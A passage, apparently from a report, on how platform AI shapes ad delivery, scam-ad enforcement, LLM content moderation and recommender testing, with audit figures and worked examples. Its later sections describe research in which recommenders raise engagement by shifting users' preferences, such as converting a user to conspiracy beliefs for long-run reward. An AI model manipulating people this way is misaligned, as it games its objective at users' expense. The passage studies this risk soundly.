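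The settlement judged VRS by coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stayed within a limit. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the government accepted, reviewed the figures every four months. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and gives these results for ads with at least 300 views:

| Limit on variance | Required share of ads | Share Meta achieved |
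|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

In the first report, Guidehouse put the share of ads within the 10% limit at 87.6% for sex and 75.6% for race. Delivery became more even as the targets rose, but about one housing ad in six still exceeded the 10% limit for race in mid-2024.

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It had no access to more detailed records and tested Meta's method on synthetic data instead. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse also ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

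Imana and colleagues' larger objection is to the targets themselves, which count views rather than people. If equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see an ad, showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would produce no variance. The targets also give an ad with few views the same weight as an ad with many. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the 19% with the most views accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet a target of 81% of ads by correcting only those with fewer views, leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a gap in the rules and do not show that Meta used it.

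### Tests from 2025 and 2026

To see what VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of real ads. Both ads in a pair had the same content, a $20 budget and similar audiences, but the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which switched VRS on. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label.

VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was mostly small even without VRS. But on average, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for a hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less, which is the same levelling down that the multiplier of 0.7 produces in the job example.

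The race result is somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS, which made those ads likely to look close to the target. The change in who saw them is real, but the researchers can't confirm from this test that Meta aims at the right proportions.

VRS seemed to have much less effect on job and credit ads, where Meta has no legal targets to meet. The audience for the hair product ad was about 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 60–65% when it had no label. This comparison is a reason to test real job ads, but it used one ad and three audiences, so it does not measure how skewed they are.

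An advertiser can also split its budget into a separate campaign for each group. Imana and colleagues found that this reached more people in every group than VRS did, and at lower cost. But US advertisers can't do this for the most sensitive ads, because platforms forbid demographic targeting for housing, jobs and credit.

Corpus and Koenecke tested ad delivery on Google Search with a state agency that was promoting help for small businesses and wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men accounted for 55.0% of the views of a campaign that bid to maximize clicks, counting only users to whom Google had assigned a gender. Men clicked more often, which may explain the skew. A second campaign, which bid for further actions on the agency's website, showed no consistent skew.

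The researchers then ran separate campaigns for men and women for six weeks in early 2025. Men's share of views in the click campaign fell from 55.0% to 52.2%, but each view cost more. These campaigns also missed everyone whose gender Google had not inferred, a group more likely to include poor and non-binary people. When the researchers added this group to the men's and women's campaigns in turn, costs fell, but men's share of views was 54.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the original share. Spending did become more equal. The original and new campaigns ran at different times of year, so the season may explain part of any change.

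Errors in demographic labels make such tests harder. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) used simulations to show that when both the skew and the sample are small, mistakes in inferred race can make a real skew look like chance. The paper proposes a statistical correction for this.

### Scam ads and the price of certainty

The auction treats a fraudulent ad like any other unless another system intervenes. If someone has clicked on a fake investment offer, the models may predict that they will click on the next one, which raises that ad's chance of winning the auction.

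In November 2025, Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's account of internal Meta documents (Horwitz 2025). Late in 2024, Meta had projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. That would be about four per daily user, based on Meta's user count for the third quarter of 2026.

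Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. It charged suspects below that threshold more to advertise, which it internally called a "penalty bid". Higher prices make it harder for suspects to win an auction, but Meta still earns money from those who pay.

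Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. Meta has also argued in court that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (September 2026).

Whether 95% is the right threshold for banning advertisers depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a classifier accurately estimates that each of 1,000 advertisers has a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would stop about 900 fraudsters and wrongly exclude about 100 honest businesses. With a 95% threshold, all 1,000 can keep advertising.

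Let H be the harm from leaving one fraudster active and C the harm from banning one honest advertiser. If p is the probability of fraud, a ban makes sense when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + H). A threshold of 0.95 minimizes the total harm only if C is 19 times H. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 0.5.

Engineers can measure how accurate the classifier is, but the values of C and H depend on whose losses the company counts. Meta loses revenue when it bans any advertiser, honest or not, but when it leaves a scam active, the victims bear most of the loss. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes at any threshold, but the company would still have to decide how many defrauded users are worth one wrongly banned business.

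### AI-generated ads and ads in chat assistants

Meta and Google now offer advertisers tools that generate pictures and write text. Ali and colleagues found in experiments that changing only an ad's picture changed who saw it, so a tool that replaces pictures could shift the audience even if the advertiser leaves the targeting alone. Because their experiments predate these tools, the size of any such effect is still unknown.

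Plaintiffs in the United States are also asking courts to decide who is responsible for an ad that a platform helps make. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reported that three users had brought a class action alleging that Meta helped create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency ads. In October, Rhode Island alleged that Meta had profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The claim that Meta helped create the ads matters because US law generally protects platforms from liability for content that others supply. Both cases rest on allegations, and neither has yet established how often a platform's tools contribute to fraud.

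Chat assistants are now used for advertising too. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalize the ads they see in its apps. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and promised to label them and keep them from influencing the answers. These are the companies' own accounts.

The experiments on Facebook and Google depended on reports that break down an ad's viewers by gender or location. In a chat, the subject of the conversation can also affect which ad appears, so a tester would have to hold the same conversation from accounts that belong to different kinds of people. To check OpenAI's promise, the tester would also have to compare answers to the same questions with ads on and off, and repeat this many times because a chatbot's answers vary even when the ad setting stays the same.

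## How do AI models decide which posts are removed?

Moderation applies to both posts and ads, and it can override the ranking models. Software may check a post during upload, when other users report it, and when its author appeals. Platforms generally start with the fastest and cheapest checks and keep the slower ones for posts that are hard to judge.

### From matching to appeal

The check that takes the least computing compares a new post with material the platform has already judged. Software turns an image or video into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for it in a database of hashes of banned files. This suits material that is illegal wherever it appears, such as images of child sexual abuse, which people often share repeatedly. Meta sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited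 Children in the last quarter of 2025, and over 2 million of them concerned shared or re-shared photos and videos. But matching can't find new material, and Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note in *CoPE* that it handles context and small alterations poorly.

For new material, platforms use classifiers, which learn from posts that people have labelled. A classifier might give each post a score for hate speech. The platform can then act automatically on the posts with the highest scores, send those in the middle range to a reviewer and leave the rest alone. Platforms often train a separate classifier for each rule and must retrain it when the rule changes. Two classifiers with similar accuracy can disagree about the same post because of minor choices during training, so whether a post stays up may depend on which one the platform uses.

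An LLM can instead read the written policy and judge whether a post breaks it. Staff can then change a rule by editing the policy. The main obstacles are cost and speed. Chakrabarti and colleagues, some of whom work for the moderation company Zentropi, argue that the largest models cost too much for billions of decisions a day, and that a model that takes more than 100 milliseconds can't filter posts in real time. A platform with a slower model must check posts after publication, when people may already have seen them. The paper's own small model, CoPE, answers in under 200 milliseconds, so it may not meet the 100-millisecond limit.

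Human reviewers handle many of the cases that software leaves undecided. Most have little room for their own judgment, because platforms give them rigid rules so that thousands of people will make the same decisions. Platforms then train classifiers on those decisions, including the mistaken ones.

When a platform decides that a post breaks a rule, it can remove the post, show it to fewer people (demotion), attach a warning label, or restrict the author's account. Users often call hidden demotion a "shadow ban". A wrong label usually does less harm than a wrong ban, so a platform can reasonably use labels when it is less certain that a post breaks a rule.

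An author who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the platform, and in the EU can also take the case to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions appealed to them directly, about half that rate, but people who go to an outside body may have stronger cases.

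An appeal can also succeed too late. Wallace reported that Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of protest, and that the account's administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation concerned the content of a particular post, so a test of how well Meta's models judge posts would not have covered this error.

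### Thresholds and rare violations

The system acts when a classifier's score is above a set threshold. Meta, for example, uses a 95% threshold for banning suspected scam advertisers. Lowering a threshold means the system misses fewer violations but acts against more users who broke no rules.

When violations are rare, even a classifier with low error rates can wrongly flag more posts than it correctly flags. Suppose a billion posts include one million (0.1%) that break a rule, and a classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 950,000 posts and wrongly flags 9.99 million (1% of 999 million). Only 8.7% of the roughly 10.9 million flagged posts break the rule.

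This classifier labels 99.0% of all posts correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would label 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure here.

The platform could raise the threshold. Suppose the classifier then catches only 60% of violations but wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless posts. The platform could instead keep the low threshold and have a second reviewer check every flagged post. Of the flagged posts, this reviewer might confirm 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones.

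| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts hit | Share of actions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 950,000 | 50,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.7% |
| High threshold | 600,000 | 400,000 | 99,900 | 85.7% |
| Low threshold and second review | 855,000 | 145,000 | 499,500 | 63.1% |

The second stage removes most of the wrongful flags and still catches far more violations than the high threshold does, but it can't recover the 50,000 violations that the classifier never flagged. People would need about 91,000 hours to review 10.9 million posts at 30 seconds each, which helps explain why platforms want LLMs to do this review.

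The assumed 5% error rate may be too low, because the harmless posts that reach the second stage are the ones the first stage wrongly flagged. If the second reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of them, only 30% of the platform's actions would be correct. The risk of such errors is higher when the classifier and the LLM have learned from the same human decisions, since they may misclassify the same jokes.

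### Meta's move to LLMs in 2026

Meta had been preparing to use LLMs in this way for some time. In May 2025, the public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted Meta as saying it was beginning to see LLMs perform better than humans "for select policy areas". In December, Meta wrote that it would move to more advanced models over the next few years.

Meta announced a shift toward AI in content moderation on 19 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would rely less on outside vendors, after long paying companies such as Accenture for human moderators. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Meta said that AI was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where adversaries keep changing tactics.

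In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of human review requests at Meta. Meta's target was 90% or more for some types of violation by the end of 2026. Summaries of the report disagree about when Meta reached the halfway level. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, while Wallace writes that Meta had reached it by June 2026, and Social Media Today described it as the current level on 25 June. The later date fits better with Meta's March statement that it was still "experimenting" with the new systems, although it was already using some LLMs in 2025. Social Media Today also applies the 90% target to content review in general, whereas the other summaries limit it to some categories.

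Meta's claims use several different comparisons:

| Claim | Compared with | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Covers languages spoken by 98% of people online (March) | About 80 languages before | A list of languages, with error rates for each |
| Catches over twice as much adult sexual solicitation (March) | What people caught | The sample, whether people and the model saw the same posts, and who decided the right answers |
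| Over 60% fewer mistakes in the same area (March) | Apparently the same people | Both error rates, and what counted as a mistake |
| About half of review requests replaced (June) | Requests that people used to handle | The number of requests, by language and type of violation |
| 13% fewer errors (June) | Human reviewers, on average | The human error rate, the sample and the version of the model |
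| 10% more violations found (June) | Human reviewers | How many violations the sample contained, including those that both missed |

The Oversight Board's co-chairs misread Meta's language claim, describing it as covering 98% of the languages that people online speak. That would be a much larger achievement, because a small share of the world's languages accounts for most speakers. Meta's actual claim is only about coverage, not how well the models work in each language.

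Percentages such as "13% fewer" also depend on the human reviewers' error rate, which is unknown. The models would get 8.7% of decisions wrong if human reviewers get 10% wrong, or 0.87% if human reviewers get 1% wrong. If Meta measured mistakes the same way in both tests, a 60% drop for sexual solicitation and a 13% drop on average would mean that some other categories improved much less or got worse.

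If Meta's most experienced reviewers supply the test's correct answers, the test can't find mistakes that those reviewers all make. A reader would also need to know which model produced the 13% figure, because heise online reported that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark.

Employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. They also said the measures of performance were insufficient, which Meta disputes. Harrison Dupré reported that Meta cited figures of 13% and 10% from its "latest tests" in November. These may come from the same round of testing or from a second one with matching results.

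Accounts of the staff cuts also differ. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian as reporting that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, which would leave some with only a third. According to Harrison Dupré's summary, they kept at least half.

It is also unclear how much of the appeals process people still handle. Meta promised in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin reports that more AI is being used to handle appeals. Both could be true if users have to get through several automated steps before reaching a person, but Meta would need to publish how many appeals get that far for anyone to check this.

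Meta's regular reports offer a partial check on the new systems. They include precision, the share of the company's actions that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label samples of posts that the company has acted on, and a third person decides when two reviewers disagree. Precision on Instagram rose from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% at the end of June 2026, while Facebook's barely changed. This fits Meta's claim of fewer mistakes, but the measure combines decisions by people and software, so it can't show how much LLMs contributed. It also leaves out violations that Meta missed.

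Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. However, Meta announced in March that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so some of the drop could come from the change in measurement.

### How LLM moderators make mistakes

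Public tests can compare different models on the same posts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing datasets into a test of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and asked each model whether to flag them. Most of the models were small ones that anyone can download, so the results don't show how well Meta's systems work, but they do show that an average score can hide large differences in performance.

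| Model | Correct overall | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 6% | 25% |

Gemma and GPT-4.1-mini have almost the same overall score, but Gemma flags nearly five times as many harmless items, while GPT-4.1-mini misses over three times as many harmful ones. If a platform replaced one with the other, who was affected by the errors would change a lot, even though accuracy would change little.

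Hu also tested four models built for moderation. They raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items. Its built-in policy covers only four types of harm, so it failed on many others.

The wording of the prompt also affects a model's decisions. Hu gave four models a choice between A (flag) and B (don't flag) on three of the sets, then swapped the letters. In four of the twelve combinations of model and set, the model switched from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging, or the reverse. Rewording the policy caused such a switch in only one combination. An auditor would therefore need the exact instructions a platform uses, as well as the name of its model.

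Half of Hu's test items were harmful, so the results don't translate directly to a live platform. Even a 6% false-alarm rate would mean about 60 million wrongful flags in the billion-post example. The real number would probably be lower, because some of the harmless test items were chosen to look suspicious, and most real posts don't.

### Knowing when to ask a person

A platform can avoid some errors by having people review posts the model is unsure about, if the model's confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right nine times out of ten when it is 90% confident. To measure the mismatch, researchers group the model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, to get a score where zero is perfect.

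In Hu's tests, the six general-purpose models in the main comparison scored between 0.13 and 0.37, and all were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a fixed number, reduced the error by a factor of about three to six. The number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models. The smallest correction would lower 99% confidence to about 85%, and the largest would lower it to about 62%.

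The correction doesn't change any decisions or how the cases rank by certainty. A well-calibrated model can still be a poor moderator. OLMo had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six models but missed the most harmful items.

Sending a model's least confident decisions to human reviewers works better if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of the items to people and measured the error rate in the half left to the model. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was confident in many of its mistakes. No platform could have people review half of all posts, but one might manage half of the posts that a classifier had already flagged.

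Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simpler model to predict when an LLM moderator would be wrong. It used the probabilities behind the LLM's answer, the confidence the LLM reported, and whether the LLM had answered that the evidence was unclear, as with a blurry video frame, or that the policy didn't cover the case. When the evidence is unclear, a senior reviewer can look for missing context, but a gap in the policy needs a new rule. Across several LLMs and two sets of posts, this method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing ways of estimating uncertainty.

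The best balance depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. If a review costs $0.50 and a wrong decision does $10 of harm, a review is worth paying for whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%, assuming the reviewer is always right. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error and found that the best threshold was near 0.5, so a person saw a case only when the LLM was more likely to be wrong than right. They estimated the cost of errors from lost business. Counting the harm to people whose posts disappear, or who see abuse that stays up, could justify far more human review.

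### Unequal errors across languages and groups

Even with Meta's 13% average improvement, moderation could become much less accurate for some users. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language, and 90% of decisions are in widely used languages. Suppose an LLM lowers the error rate to 7.8% in those languages but raises it to 16.8% in all others. The overall error rate would fall to 8.7%, a 13% reduction, but speakers of the less common languages would face 68% more errors.

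Meta hasn't published the figures that would confirm or rule out such a pattern. Its employees' complaints about languages other than English, and the earlier finding that its systems flagged Arabic posts more than Hebrew ones, are reasons to look for one. LLMs could also improve moderation in languages with little training data, which the Oversight Board's co-chairs list among the possible benefits. They ask Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

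Translation can introduce errors. During Brazil's 2026 election, Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into one calling him "future president", Wallace reported. The complaint was about a translation feature and doesn't show that Meta's moderation models made the same mistake. But a moderation system that relied on such a translation would be judging the post on the wrong meaning.

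Groups that share a language can face different errors too. In one of Hu's examples, a person described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing, and Llama and Mistral, another small model, both flagged it. OLMo passed a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. These are single examples, and Hu tested only English and did not compare error rates by group or dialect. Comparing them would require enough harmless and harmful posts by or about each group to measure both kinds of error.

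### The EU's record of moderation decisions

The DSA requires online platforms to explain each moderation decision to the user and send a record of it to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over 180 days, of which 43% were fully automated. The figures cover more than social media, and shops and marketplaces probably account for much of the total because unsafe or prohibited products were among the most common violations.

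Studies of social media have found different levels of automation. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million decisions by eight very large platforms and found that software enforced the vast majority. The database of these decisions has separate fields for how a platform found a post and how it decided what to do, as *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) explains, so a post that software finds and a person removes isn't fully automated.

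Platforms fill in these fields inconsistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million records from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports for the same period. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta's reports described extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, even though it often acted almost instantly. The 43% figure therefore partly reflects how platforms label their decisions.

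Even the number of decisions can differ widely between a platform's own report and the database. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules for user content, but the database contained only 170,000 of them.

The platforms' reports also include error rates for their automated systems. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a precision of 96%, but a recall of only 52%. Recall is the share of all violations that a system catches, so Facebook's automation missed nearly half. As in the billion-post example, a system can have near-perfect accuracy and still miss many violations when violations are rare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for ads, but the gap is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

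The EU requires these error rates for each of its 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, which can hide poor results for people who speak a minority language. The requirement covers only official EU languages, so even a complete report could leave out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak.

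## Why do tests before release miss what these systems do?

The error rates that platforms report under the DSA come from systems already in use. Before release, engineers rely mostly on records of how people used the previous version. Academic research on recommenders also relies mostly on such records, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026).

The recommender that does best in an offline evaluation often doesn't do best with real users, as *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) notes. Even the offline ranking can change if researchers split the same data differently, for example by testing on random records instead of the most recent ones.

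### Logs record only what the old system showed

If the old system never showed someone a gardening video, its logs contain no evidence of whether that person would have watched one. A tester who treats the missing record as a lack of interest will mark down a new system for recommending gardening videos, even if the person would have loved them.

There is a partial remedy when the old system chose partly at random and engineers know the probabilities it used. It is called the inverse-propensity estimator:

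Estimated reward = average of (reward × new probability / old probability)

The reward is whatever the tester wants to measure, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The two probabilities are the chances that the new and old systems would show that item to that user. If the old system showed an item 1% of the time and the new one would show it 20% of the time, each record of it counts twenty times (0.20 / 0.01).

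Suppose a log covers 10,000 visits, and on each visit the old system showed one of two videos:

| | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 9,900 | 990 | 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81 | 800 |
| Video B | 100 | 30 | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 | 600 |

The old system got clicks on 10.2% of visits, and the estimate for the new one is 1,400 / 10,000, or 14%. The method is right on average, but here the 100 viewers of video B, 1% of the records, supply 43% of the estimate. Video B could easily have had 21 or 39 clicks by chance, which would have made the estimate 12.2% or 15.8%. The 10,000 weighted records give an estimate only about as precise as 2,150 unweighted records would.

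The difficulty grows when the tester cares about a series of posts, as with cumulative harm, because the ratios multiply. If the new system is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, a record of all ten has a weight of about 58. If the old system had zero probability of making a choice, there is no record of that choice to weight. A system that always sorts by score, without randomness, gives most items a probability of zero.

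Some platforms therefore insert a few random items into their feeds. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this helps, using KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou. Kuaishou's software had occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The paper compared these insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, users watched 34% of a video when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was inserted at random. Data from ordinary recommendations therefore make the videos look far more popular than they would be with a random audience, although differences in position or time of day may explain part of the gap.

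The insertions corrected this overall level well. When the researchers adjusted for differences between users and used the random average as an anchor, the error in average viewing per content category fell by 80%. But the error in the differences between categories fell by only 21%, and the order of the categories did not reliably improve. A separate correction for each category, learned over nine days and applied to the next eight, worked better, cutting the average error from 0.185 to 0.025 on a scale where 1 means watching the whole video. That result covers one platform and one short period. The dataset also can't show how people would react to a completely different feed, because each insertion changed only one video.

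Zhang and colleagues also simulated logs in which the old system had rarely made the choices under test. Weighting left the equivalent of only 5.3% of the records. Even with the exact probabilities, weighting gave a larger error in the differences between categories than a cruder adjustment that ignored those probabilities. Collecting five times as many records per user roughly halved the error.

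### Feedback loops make a system's choices look better

Platforms also train new models on these logs, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose videos A and B are equally good, but a recommender puts A first and B tenth, and people click the first item six times as often as the tenth. A model trained on those clicks may score A much higher than B and put it first for more people. A tester who compares the model's predictions with other records from the same period will find the predictions accurate, because people clicked A more in those records too, as a result of its higher position.

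In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied feedback loops by simulating 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user chose one item, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the recommender had placed it. Users would choose the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if they expected to like it about six times as much.

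The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on each user's true preferences. When they trained the recommenders only once, users' choices temporarily became slightly more alike. When they retrained them at every step, similar users' choices overlapped more than with the ideal recommender. The overlap kept growing, but users did not get correspondingly more value from what they chose. Users who got less value generally made choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour.

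Chaney and colleagues warn that data collected while one recommender is in use favours similar recommenders in tests. MovieLens, a film website whose data researchers often use, recommends films by finding patterns across many users' tastes. Other recommenders that work the same way will probably do well on its data, whether or not they would suit people better.

A later simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), started from real purchases on Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm. It retrained eight recommenders every simulated month for two years and varied how often users followed the recommendations. Individual users' consumption became less varied over time with every recommender. Yet at the end, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had more varied listening, and some of the recommenders had a similar but weaker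 effect on Amazon. A single comparison at that point would miss the decline and suggest that recommenders broaden people's tastes.

The recommenders may not be the only cause of this narrowing. The paper reports it at all levels of use tested, which included ignoring recommendations entirely. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items already popular with them or with everyone, which could narrow their choices without any recommender.

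### Users may change too

The users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation had fixed tastes, but real people's tastes change, and recommendations may be one of the reasons. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a system rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that people become easier to predict. Engineers usually intend only the first, but the system is rewarded equally for both.

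The researchers built small tests for this problem. In one, an algorithm repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which lowered its current reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. The algorithm was supposed to maximize only its current reward, and the baseline algorithms correctly avoided that action. But algorithms often failed the test when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that gave up current reward could score better at the next comparison and so be kept, even though each copy was trained to maximize only current reward.

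Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender in which showing people a topic always increased their interest in it. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers' remedy was to keep moving the models between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. It worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

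X's ranking formula adds up predicted reactions to one post, so it doesn't plan ahead. But if a company keeps whichever versions of its system increase use over several weeks, it could end up favouring versions that change their users, much as population-based training did.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes moved towards what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes were also more predictable, and therefore easier to engage. The researchers compared a recommender that maximized long-run engagement with one that maximized only the next response, and with a third that took a penalty for changing users' preferences:

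| Recommender | Engagement | Value judged by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The second recommender would score highest on a test that measured only engagement, even though users would have rated it worst by their original preferences. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that this won't be true everywhere.

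A planning horizon is how far ahead a system counts rewards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why it matters with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one he is shown scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that looks only one step ahead does so. A system that looks three steps ahead converts him, because that scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The paper proves, for simple cases in which preferences can change once and never change back, that if the changed user brings a higher average reward, a system with a long enough horizon does best by causing the change.

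Having a system optimize over a shorter horizon does not solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. The researchers also compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's past, present or future preferences should count. Each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that it did very little.

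These results concern incentives and do not come from observing people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes an experiment in which a music recommender told people whether they would like each song before they heard it. These predictions affected their ratings, and a prediction of dislike lowered ratings more when people trusted the system more. But people rated each song right after hearing it, so the experiment does not show a lasting change in taste.

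### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment on a Chinese short-video app followed people for longer. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

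During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the boosted group compared with the rest, and total use rose by 2.18%. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, so the effect on those who received one was much larger. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The boost had no detectable effect on people who stayed off the app at night, or on live-stream viewing time, which the campaign did not target. Both results are evidence that the boost caused the increase.

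Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that these users' reactions to the reminders supplied the missing data. The later feeds partly fit this explanation. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9% of its usual level and the share about books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained tended to be those popular with fans of celebrity videos.

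However, celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%. Users also watched a larger proportion of the videos they received in almost every category. The recommendations may have suited them better, or the campaign may have changed what they liked. The experiment is strong evidence that a small change can alter behaviour for weeks, but weaker evidence about why this happens.

### Parts that work alone can fail together

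Each part of the sleep campaign worked as intended. The videos told people to go to bed, the boost put the videos in late-night feeds, and the recommender learned from what people watched. Testing the three parts separately would have found nothing wrong.

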